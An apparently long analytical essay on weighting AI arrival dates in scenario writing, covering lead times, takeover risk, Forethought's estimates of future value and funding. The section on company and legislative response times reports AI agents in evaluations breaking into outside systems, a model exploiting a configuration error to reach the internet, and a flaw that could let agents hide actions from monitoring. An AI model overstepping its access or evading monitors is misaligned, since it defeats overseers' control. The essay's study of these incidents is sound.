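People may have less time than the arrival date suggests. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that planners should work back from the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He gave three examples of how this could happen before any AI controls the world:

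- A company keeps a superhuman system contained, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Rivals will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down.
- AI tools for persuasion have made public debate so tribal that companies and governments will not take the risk seriously.

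A captured political system or a broken public debate could rule out effective action years before AI reaches any of the usual milestones. Kokotajlo also thought people might lose their influence gradually over several years, and that this might already have begun. But some influence may outlast the arrival date, especially if the milestone is full automation of AI research. Greenblatt, for example, places many of the important decisions after that milestone.

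Suppose an action takes d years to have an effect, and the last moment when that effect is useful comes g years before AI arrives. If someone starts today, the action has no leverage in worlds where AI arrives in less than d + g years. For example, an action that takes a year and must take effect at least six months before arrival does nothing for a world in which AI arrives within eighteen months. If people keep their influence after arrival, g is negative and they have more time.

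If a project's lead time is fixed, its leverage is zero when AI arrives before the project can finish, highest when AI arrives just as it finishes, and lower for later arrivals because more people have joined the field. Real lead times are uncertain, so the rise is more gradual. For example, a hypothetical project might be equally likely to finish at any point between six months and two and a half years from now. If it finishes in time, its value falls by a fifth for each year later that AI arrives. Logarithmic returns would produce this decline if the field's total work grew by 25% a year.

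| Time until the last useful moment | Chance that the project is ready | Value if ready | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1 year | 25% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 years | 75% | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 2.5 years | 100% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 years | 100% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 8 years | 100% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A world with two and a half years left offers nearly three times as much leverage as a world with one year left, which offers little more than a world with eight years left. The argument from scarcity accounts only for the third column, where finished work is most valuable in the nearest worlds.

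### The scenario's own delays

A scenario takes time to have an effect, because someone has to write it, publish it and get it to readers, who then have to decide what to do. Suppose a team starts work in December 2026 on a story in which AI arrives at the end of 2027. After six months of writing and review, they finish in June. If the story takes two months to reach the right people, and those people take another month to decide, they start to act in September. If action stops being useful three months before AI arrives, they have about one month to act.

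A scenario can reach powerful readers quickly. The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview that May, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. But mentioning a scenario is much easier than acting on it, so we can't infer much from this about how long a decision takes. Writers have more control over how long the writing takes. Adding a short branch to an existing scenario might take weeks instead of months, which would leave readers more time to prepare for an arrival in 2027.

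### How long companies, legislatures and a research centre took

AI companies acted fastest in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release.

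OpenAI held back a larger training run until it had new safety requirements in place, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these measures had delayed the release of Astra, OpenAI's next model, by some weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

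Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar measures. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In April, it had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month so that staff could rebuild them. In a separate security effort that spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer.

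Both companies could move quickly because their decision-makers already controlled the training runs and could pause them without inventing anything new or getting anyone else's consent. They were also responding to something that had already happened, while readers of a scenario have to act before they know whether it will. Fast action can also miss important problems. Anthropic admits that its spring security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and the incidents it disclosed in July happened in an outside organisation's evaluation environment.

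Legislation took much longer. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models. The governor signed it that December and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

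Illinois had the laws in New York and California to build on when its governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Some disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers' duties to have a safety framework and independent audits begin on 1 January 2028. If AI arrives in 2027, those duties will come too late.

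New York also provides a recent example of how long it takes to start a research organisation. On 21 January 2026 the governor announced an AI research centre at the State University of New York at Binghamton, with a $30 million gift and $25 million of state money (SUNY, *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center*, 2026). She opened it in November (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). Even with money and a host university, the centre took nearly ten months to open, and its evaluations will take more time.

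| Action | Counted from | Milestone reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some of its models running | Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | July 2026 | Immediate |
| OpenAI restarts its held-back training run with new safeguards | Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | 28 August 2026 | About six weeks |
| Anthropic completes most of its security targets | April 2026 | Early summer 2026 | Two to three months |
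| Illinois' disclosure and whistleblower rules start | Signing, July 2026 | January 2027 | Six months |
| New York's research centre opens | Announcement, January 2026 | November 2026 | Ten months |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Passage, June 2025 | January 2027 | Eighteen months |
| Illinois' audit duty starts | Signing, July 2026 | January 2028 | Eighteen months |

The table understates how long the laws took because it leaves out drafting and campaigning. A legislature might act much faster in an emergency, but neither of these laws shows how fast.

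### Who can act in a world one year away

At the end of 2026, an arrival at the end of 2027 leaves one year to act. Most people who can still act in that world already have a relevant position. Staff at AI companies can pause training, strengthen monitoring or move colleagues to security work. Outside evaluators with access to those companies can also prompt changes. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though The Straits Times reports that the two organisations have not checked the repairs.

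Officials can use existing laws. From January, developers covered by the RAISE Act must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, and the largest must send quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. By contrast, someone who must first finish a degree, found an institute or get a new law passed probably cannot help in time, and funders can help only if they find people who can start at once.

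Lead time has mattered more since the November revisions, because Lifland and colleagues now put so much probability on 2027. Suppose a writer accepts a 50% chance of arrival in 2027 and gives 25% each to 2028–2030 and later dates. People already in position might have leverage of 4, 3 and 1 in those three periods, while people who need at least two years to prepare might have 0, 3 and 1.

| Arrival date | Probability | Share for people already in position | Share for people who need two years |
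|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 2028–2030 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| After 2030, or never | 25% | 8% | 25% |

Under leverage weighting, the second group gets no branches set in 2027, although that year has half the probability. Most of the group's branches are still early if "early" extends to 2030.

### Whether risk raises or lowers leverage

People who have time to act still have to decide whether to focus on the most dangerous worlds. Greenblatt says his view that riskier worlds offer more leverage depends on how high he thinks the risk is and which work he thinks has the most leverage. Delaney's firefighting argument also favours early worlds, but only if overall risk is low.

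The opposing view is that people should work where they can still succeed. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, urges people facing bad odds to look for real ways to win, perhaps through safety methods that could work or policies that would buy time. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* gives the related example of a council vote, where lobbying members seems more effective when the vote is evenly balanced than when the result is nearly settled.

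Both views fit a logistic success curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Let x measure how far people's preparation exceeds the difficulty of the problem, with x = 0 giving an even chance of success. The chance of success is then

P = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and its slope, the gain from a small increase in x, is P(1 − P). The slope is 0.25 when P is 0.5, 0.09 when P is 0.1 and about 0.02 when P is 0.02. The same small improvement in preparation therefore raises the chance of success almost thirteen times as much in an evenly balanced world as in a nearly hopeless one. It also does little in a world that is already very safe.

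Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule has no such peak, because every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. The logistic curve is more realistic if people think the problem is more likely to be moderately difficult than very easy or very hard.

Let a be the chance of success in the early world and b the chance in the late one. If a unit of effort improves preparation equally in both, the difference between their leverages is

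a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (b − a)(a + b − 1).

If the early world is riskier, b is larger than a. The early world then has more leverage exactly when a + b is more than 1, which means the chances of catastrophe in the two worlds add up to less than 100%.

| Catastrophe if AI arrives early | Catastrophe if AI arrives late | Early slope | Late slope | Early leverage ÷ late leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
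| 40% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 98% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Greenblatt's claim holds for someone who believes the risks in the top two rows. It can also hold in the third row if effort is at least 2.8 times as effective in the early world because work there is scarcer and better aimed. That is just below the range of 2.9 to 7.2 calculated earlier for a 2028 arrival compared with a 2035 one. If the risk were 98% in the early world and 50% in the late one, the early world would need an advantage of nearly 13. Lead time can also reverse the comparison. If a project has only a 25% chance of being ready in the early world, an advantage of 2.9 shrinks to about 0.7.

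The firefighting argument works best when risk is low at every date. If the chance of catastrophe is Q, the slope is Q(1 − Q), which is close to Q when Q is small. Each range of dates then has about the same share of the weighted leverage as of the total risk. Suppose early arrival has a 20% probability and a 10% risk, while late arrival has an 80% probability and a 1% risk. Early worlds then account for 71% of the total risk and 69% of the weighted leverage. If the risks were instead 98% and 50%, early worlds would account for 33% of the total risk but only about 2% of the weighted leverage.

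Greenblatt's claim can also be defended when the risk is very high, because some actions may remove a fixed fraction of the risk instead of raising x by a fixed amount. Suppose a monitoring system prevents one in every hundred catastrophes. It lowers a 98% risk by 0.98 percentage points and a 50% risk by only 0.5, so it does the most good in the most dangerous worlds. Whether riskier worlds offer more leverage therefore depends partly on what people do in them.

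People who would give up on early worlds need to be confident that those worlds are nearly hopeless. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability of success in the early world is only 2%, and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average slope is about 0.043, more than twice the slope for someone who is sure of the 2%. More than half of that average comes from the 50% case, even though it is much less likely. "Playing to your outs" can therefore mean working on an early world in which success is still possible, such as one where a frightening incident makes rival companies willing to pause.

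### Plans prepared in advance

People can shorten a lead time by doing some of the work beforehand. Suppose a response takes eighteen months from scratch, and fifteen months go into drafting a plan, testing it and finding people to carry it out. If somebody has already done this, the response takes three months. It can then help in worlds where eighteen months would be too long, and the scarcity of other work in those worlds is again a reason to favour early dates.

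OpenAI's new monitoring rules take this approach. When the system raises a top-priority alert, the teams on call have 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm. If they cannot be sure that it is, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They do not first have to debate whether a pause is justified in principle. New York's reporting system is similar, since officials will not have to wait for a new law to give them the right to be told about an incident in 2027.

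Advance planning matters even more if events speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make important and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. A government that needs eighteen months to pass a law would fall further behind with each decision.

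An early scenario may persuade people to prepare. A company that expects transformative AI in 2045 has little reason to decide in 2026 who can stop a training run at short notice. Writers can also do some of the planning. In a 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo discusses *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out a policy for delaying superintelligence. Officials who wanted such a delay could start from that policy, though they would still need the authority to act and the cooperation of the companies.

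But preparation only helps if people finish it in time. If they start the eighteen-month response in December 2026, the plan is ready in March 2028 and takes effect that June, too late for any arrival in 2027. A story set in 2027 may therefore do most of its good in worlds where AI arrives in 2028 or 2029, by persuading readers to make plans that are ready by then. To help with an arrival in 2027, the story has to show people using powers they already have, such as a company pausing its own training or a regulator acting on an incident report.

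## What success is worth at different arrival dates

Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the survivors go on to build a better world. Neglectedness and lead time affect how much an action lowers the risk of catastrophe, but we can't infer from them how good the future will be if the action succeeds. If humanity's prospects after avoiding a takeover are better when AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, the same reduction in risk is worth more in the 2035 scenario.

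Mia Taylor, a research fellow at Forethought, and William MacAskill tried to estimate this difference in a rough note in January 2026. They compare leverage, but not probability, across the three branches described earlier, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought warns that it is less confident in the note's methods and conclusions.

### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

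Taylor and MacAskill divide impact on the long-term future into two products:

- Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without takeover.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in the value of a future without takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Someone might have this kind of impact by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

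Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it. K runs from 0, the value of a future after takeover, to 1, the value of the best achievable future. With 0 marking what happens without the effort and 1 what happens with it, the formula in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, is

gain = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

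Each product has one factor that people can change and one that they have to take as given. Debates about leverage usually cover only the first. Suppose a researcher could lower takeover risk by 1.2 percentage points in a 2027 world and by 1 point in a 2035 world, and that a future without takeover is worth 0.21 in the 2027 world and 0.27 in the 2035 world. The gains are then 0.0025 and 0.0027, so the later world is slightly better even though the reduction in risk is smaller.

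The same thing can happen with trajectory impact. Suppose someone could raise K by 0.012 in the 2027 world, where the chance of avoiding takeover is 50%, or by 0.010 in the 2035 world, where it is 70%. The gains are then 0.006 in the 2027 world and 0.007 in the 2035 world.

### The estimate, factor by factor

To estimate K, the authors assume that nearly all the expected value of the future lies in "near-best" outcomes, and that any of several failures in the next century would make such an outcome very unlikely. K is then the chance of avoiding all of those failures. They multiply four probabilities:

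- avoiding extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources;
- avoiding other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a great-power war;
- giving power to enough people with good enough values, meaning values that would become near-best ones after careful reflection;
- avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining, in which people fix their values too early, suppress important ideas or cannot strike deals with people whose values differ.

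A fifth factor covers whatever else a near-best future needs. The paper takes no strong view on how this factor varies with the arrival date, so it sets it to 1 throughout. Each percentage in the table assumes that humanity has avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above.

| Factor | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
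| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value stated in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Value from multiplying the factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

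Two of the stated values don't match the product of their factors. MacAskill's factors for 2045 give 0.042 instead of 0.043, which is a trivial difference. Taylor's give 0.157 instead of 0.14, which is too large a gap for rounding to explain. Her 75% figure for concentration of power in 2045 is also a little high, since the inputs she lists give about 72.5%, but using that lowers the product only to 0.152.

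Neither discrepancy changes the ranking, which for both authors is 2035, then 2027, then 2045. The correction does narrow Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045, making her 2035 future worth 75% more than her 2045 one instead of the 93% given in the note.

Comparing 2027 with 2035 is more useful for a scenario writer. By the note's figures, the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world according to Taylor, and 54% more according to MacAskill. Someone trying to prevent takeover should therefore favour 2027 only if they can lower the risk by at least that much more in the 2027 world.

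### Which country leads, and how fast AI improves

The estimates for concentration of power depend heavily on which country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist it. Taylor gives enough detail to reconstruct her figures. She assumes about a 50% chance of extreme concentration if China gains such an advantage.

| Taylor's inputs and the resulting risk | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
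|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the United States does | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of a coup if the United States does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Risk of extreme concentration through China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Risk through the United States | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Total risk | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

The total risk changes little between the 2027 and 2045 worlds, but its source changes almost completely. About four-fifths of it comes from an American coup in the 2027 world, while nine-tenths comes through China in the 2045 world. MacAskill's inputs have the same pattern. He puts the chance that the United States beats China to AGI at 95%, 80% and 50% for the three dates, and the risk of concentration at 50% in China and 10–20% in the United States.

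Forethought expects China to catch up partly because it will have had time to build its own advanced chips. A late acceleration in AI may also depend more on mass-producing chips, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly.

The paper gives two reasons why progress after a late milestone would probably be slower. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improves fastest and will probably be automated first, so an early acceleration is more likely to be sudden and driven by software. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, the milestone comes later and progress after it is slower too.

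Slower progress gives governments more warning and more time to use AI systems to find solutions. Forethought thinks this helps most with dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as pandemics, and least with the corruption of human values, the area where Forethought's estimates are lowest.

Each extra year before superintelligence adds some risk of other catastrophes. AI may make engineered pandemics easier for years before superintelligence can provide a defence, and great powers may be most likely to fight while they are racing towards it. Both authors therefore give later dates a lower chance of avoiding such catastrophes, though the effect on K is only about 2–3% between 2027 and 2045.

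### Values and reflection

Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of early futures, but that row accounts for only a small part of the difference in Taylor and MacAskill's table. Moving from 2027 to 2035 raises K by 5% through that row in Taylor's estimates and by 8% in MacAskill's. The two rows on values and reflection together raise it by 25% and 47%. One explanation is that the definition of extreme concentration only covers groups of at most 20 people. Both Taylor and MacAskill worry about slightly larger groups holding power, but they count that under values.

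Taylor thinks leaders in a 2027 world are particularly likely to commit hastily to values that are not quite right. MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism have good enough values, which helps explain why his figures in this row are less than a third of hers. He thinks such people are most likely to have influence in the 2035 world and least likely to have it in the 2045 world.

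Taylor and MacAskill both think that open societies are more likely to let the best ideas win when people reflect on their values, and Taylor thinks such societies are most likely in the 2035 world. But AI might also produce ideas so persuasive that they change people's values in ways they would never have endorsed. Taylor worries about this most in the 2045 world, and her estimate for reflection falls from 55% in 2035 to 40% in 2045. MacAskill's barely falls, partly because a state that controls information might protect its citizens from such ideas. Both rate 2045 as worse than 2035 overall, but most of the gap comes from reflection in Taylor's estimates and from values in MacAskill's.

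### How easily the ranking could change

The authors admit that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They first expected later futures to be better, because early ones seemed so chaotic, but became unsure after thinking through China's growing chances. Taylor calls her numbers in three of the four rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection.

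Small changes to these estimates would alter the ranking. If Taylor raised her 2027 figures for values from 57% to 65% and for reflection from 50% to 57%, her 2027 and 2035 futures would be about equally valuable. MacAskill's 2045 future would be as valuable as his 2027 one if he raised his estimate of the chance of avoiding failures of reflection in 2045 by 1.5 percentage points. Their agreement is weak support for the ranking because they used the same model and discussed the arguments with each other.

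The assumption about near-best futures matters even more. Under it, a peaceful, prosperous but unremarkable future is worth almost nothing. If futures that avoid takeover but fall short of near-best are instead worth, on average, half as much as the best, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 shrinks to about 5% with Taylor's probabilities and 2% with MacAskill's. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and live decently can almost ignore the difference between the dates when deciding how much survival is worth.

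The note also offers little guidance on the dates between its branches. Taylor's estimate of the chance of a decisive Chinese advantage rises by 20 percentage points from 2027 to 2035, or about 2.5 points a year if the rise is steady. The estimate therefore gives a writer hardly any reason to prefer 2027 to 2029.

### Which dates suit which work

| Type of work | Arrival date with the most leverage, according to Forethought | Main reason |
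|---|---|---|
| Direct work against takeover by well-informed people who can start now | Nearer 2027 | They can reduce risk by enough to outweigh the better future in 2035 |
| Funding work against takeover | Nearer 2035 | Large sums are easier to spend well |
| Improving the future beyond survival | Around 2045, tentatively | Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover |

The recommendation for direct workers fits the earlier estimate, based on neglectedness and relevance, that work on a 2028 arrival has 2.9 to 7.2 times the leverage of work on a 2035 arrival. Even 2.9 is well above the note's threshold of 1.3 to 1.5. But the estimate applies only to people who can finish something useful before AI arrives.

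In its reasoning about work on better futures, Forethought relies on the claim that takeover is more likely to be avoided at later dates. More people will have worked on the problem by then, and slower progress makes it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Forethought sees one good argument for the opposite view. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make it easier to train them to act on human values, and an early superintelligence is more likely to come from today's methods.

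The paper doesn't put numbers on the chance of avoiding takeover. If it were 50% in the 2027 world, 70% in the 2035 world and 80% in the 2045 world, the same improvement in the future would be worth 1.6 times as much in 2045 as in 2027. For someone who already puts the chance at 90% in 2027, a higher chance of avoiding takeover could make the improvement worth at most 1.11 times as much at a later date, because the chance can't exceed 100%. The case for 2045 is therefore much weaker for people who think early takeover is unlikely, unless they also expect to improve the future more at later dates.

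Forethought is unsure whether people will be better able to improve outcomes if AI arrives later. They will have more resources and should understand the problems better, since researchers have only recently studied some of them, including AI-enabled coups, in depth. But they will probably have less influence over the leading AI projects.

Some work on better futures may have the most leverage in early worlds. In Taylor's figures, US coups account for 18.7 points of risk in 2027, 5.5 in 2035 and 2.5 in 2045. If a safeguard removed a tenth of that risk at each date, it would do about twice as much good in 2027 as in 2035, and about six times as much as in 2045. This estimate uses her other factors and the invented chances of avoiding takeover above. So someone working to prevent US coups might reasonably ignore the general advice to focus on 2045.

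### Money that comes too late

Forethought expects that if advanced AI arrives in 2027, the AI safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money well, because new projects and researchers would not be ready in time. If it arrives later, funders could build up more gradually and might also spend large sums on AI labour.

Much of the new money isn't available yet. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. A gift made that April would leave less than nine months to hire people and get results before an arrival at the end of 2027.

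Funders also need people to find and check projects. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, lukeprog (2026) wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety in the next several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. When the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, a similar amount usually goes unspent for another year.

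The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, replied that he could name five organisations able to put an extra $10 million each to good use. lukeprog answered that some groups have funding gaps because they want a wider range of funders or are waiting for a review, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Alexander's examples matter to a donor with $10 million, but they total $50 million, so they are little evidence of whether the field can absorb tens of billions.

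Since then, Coefficient Giving has sped up. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. It took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But grantees still need time to spend the money. Its recent grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and one of $68 million to the research group Epoch AI covers three, so both probably run past the end of 2027.

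In Chuzeville's rough scenario model (*AI safety philanthropic capital*, 2026), the money available for AI safety jumps to $6.84 billion a year in 2028, and the field cannot absorb all of it until 2033. The model is one person's work and already looks too pessimistic, because it allows for only $0.92 billion of responsible spending in 2028, about half of what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026. Even if the field grows much faster than the model assumes, a large fund could still have most of its money left at the end of 2027.

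Suppose a large fund could usefully spend only a fifth of its money before a 2027 arrival, but all of it before a 2035 arrival. To make up for the unspent money and the less valuable future, each dollar spent in the early world would have to reduce takeover risk about 6.5 to 7.8 times as much as a dollar spent in the late one. That is around the top of the range estimated for direct work. A small donor who can pay for a researcher to start next month would not have to leave money unspent, and may be in a position more like that of direct workers than that of the large fund.

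### Greenblatt's disagreement

In his March 2026 reply to Ord's essay for Forethought, Greenblatt says the counterargument he takes most seriously is that a large share of work should go to improving the future beyond survival, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain about both.

Whether a large share should go to such work depends partly on how valuable the future already is. Raising P, the chance of avoiding takeover, by one percentage point adds 0.01 × K, and raising K by 0.01 adds 0.01 × P. If P is 70% in the 2035 world, the increase in K is worth about 2.5 times as much as the increase in P with Taylor's estimate of K, and 10 times as much with MacAskill's. This supports the counterargument only if raising K is about as easy as reducing the risk of takeover, which the note does not estimate.

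Delaney, who commented on a draft of the note, argues that the best futures need more time, but adds that autocracies may lead AI development by then, which would make those futures less valuable. He still finds the reasons for early dates a bit stronger overall. A reader of his post suggested a grid with particular actions as rows, date ranges as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. The example of American coups suggests that such a grid would be more useful than a single recommendation for everyone working on better futures.

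### The effect on the claim about leverage

If Taylor and MacAskill are right, whether effort made now does more good in early worlds depends on who makes the effort and what it is for. The claim remains plausible for people who can immediately work directly against takeover, though the advantage of early worlds is smaller than comparing risk reduction alone suggests. It is doubtful for large funders and may be false for people working to improve the future beyond ensuring survival.

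The effect on a scenario set can be large. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 20%, and the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% in a 2027 world and 70% in a 2035 world, with Taylor's values for K. Half the readers work against takeover and can reduce the risk by 2.9 percentage points in the early world or 1 point in the late one. The other half work on better futures and can raise K by 0.01 in either world.

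In a set of scenarios for readers working against takeover, 36% would have early arrival dates, compared with 42% if the writer counted only risk reduction. In a set for readers working on better futures, 15% would be early, which is less than the probability of early arrival. In a set for both groups, 22% would be early, almost exactly the probability of early arrival.

That result depends on how much the second group can achieve. If they could raise K by only 0.0025 at either date, the share for the combined audience would rise to 29%. So a writer who wants to over-represent early dates for a general audience needs to judge both how hard it is to improve the future and how hard it is to prevent a takeover.

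## Does a rule for dividing effort also divide scenarios?

The sources' estimates of leverage measure what people achieve with their own time and money. The pages of a scenario set reduce risk only if somebody reads them and acts differently as a result. Before applying these estimates to a scenario set, the writer has to ask how a page leads to an action, and whether the set is meant to prompt action at all.

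### From pages to actions

For one group of readers, the expected good from a branch is

p × c × g,

where p is the probability of its range of dates, c is the chance that the branch changes what a reader does, and g is how much more good the new action does than the old one if AI arrives in that range. Estimates of leverage help with g but leave out c. Suppose a branch about 2028 could make a safety researcher's work more useful by 4 units and an official's by 1.5. If it changes the plans of 2% of the researchers and 10% of the officials, it does 0.08 units of good per researcher and 0.15 per official in worlds where AI arrives that year. The researchers have more leverage, but the branch does nearly twice as much good through the officials, perhaps because they had no plan for 2028 before they read it.

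Specialists may gain little from another reminder that early dates matter. The Multiplier post is unsure whether the AI safety field divides its effort very differently from the post's leverage-weighted shares. If the two divisions are close, moving specialists between dates would achieve little, and a scenario would help them mainly by improving their work on the dates they already have in mind. The case for extra early branches would then depend on governments and other readers who, in Ord's view, still neglect early arrival.

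### Three uses of a scenario set

Some writers mainly want to tell readers what they expect to happen. The AI Futures Project, for example, announced *AI 2027* as its best guess about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. Weighting scenarios by probability suits this purpose. An accurate forecast also helps readers decide what to do, and they can combine it with their own leverage. If the writer has already weighted the scenarios by leverage, those readers will count leverage twice.

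The choice of scenarios can convey a forecast even when the writer states no probabilities. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes how central banks use scenarios to brief the committees that set interest rates. When the scenarios have no explicit weights, staff who have become less optimistic convey this by adding bad scenarios or removing good ones.

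Other writers want their readers to act, so the readers' leverage matters rather than the writer's. A former employee of an AI company might have the most leverage in 2027 worlds, because she has friends who still work there. But if she writes for school inspectors, who have no such friends, her own leverage is irrelevant to how she should divide her scenarios.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) favour this use in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction. It advises planners to spend less time debating precise probabilities and to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and under-prepared for, as they do with a possible conflict over Taiwan. *AI National Security Scenarios* similarly urges governments to start with the most challenging scenarios,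 partly because AI may arrive soon.

These criteria cover stakes and neglectedness but not lead time. An arrival in 2027 meets all three of RAND's criteria, but a ministry that needs eighteen months to act could not use a branch about it. One reason to write difficult scenarios anyway, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that plans for them often work in easier ones too. They also point out that decision-makers learn little from a 20% forecast about whether their own actions would change it. A branch meant to prompt action should therefore show what the action changes, perhaps with two endings.

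A third group of writers wants to test a plan. In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called for stress-testing AI policy proposals against concrete scenarios. Planners in other fields already have a method for this. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes robust decision-making, in which analysts look for policies that perform well across many futures instead of the best policy for one. They run a proposed policy through a simulation many times, find the conditions in which it does worse than the alternatives, and write those conditions up as scenarios.

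The student in the Multiplier post can use the same method to decide whether to start work in 2027 or first take the two-year degree that would make her 40% more effective. In the table, one unit of impact is what she would achieve in a year of work without the degree.

| AI arrives at the end of | Straight to work | Degree first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 0 | Work, by 2 |
| 2030 | 4 | 2.8 | Work, by 1.2 |
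| 2033 | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| 2036 | 10 | 11.2 | Degree, by 1.2 |

She would choose the same plan in branches about 2028 and 2030, and a branch about 2033 wouldn't help her choose. She needs one branch before 2033 and one after, each far enough from that date for the choice to matter. In general, a test should weight a range of dates by its probability multiplied by the loss from following the wrong plan there. Someone facing a different decision would need branches around a different date.

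*Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, uses a weaker standard. It counts a story as relevant if something the decision-maker cares about has changed by the end. In its example, based on a planning exercise at Shell, a story about a war becomes relevant only when it reaches the embargo that cuts an oil importer's capacity. The student's branches for 2028 and 2030 could both pass this test, even though the 2030 branch would not change her decision.

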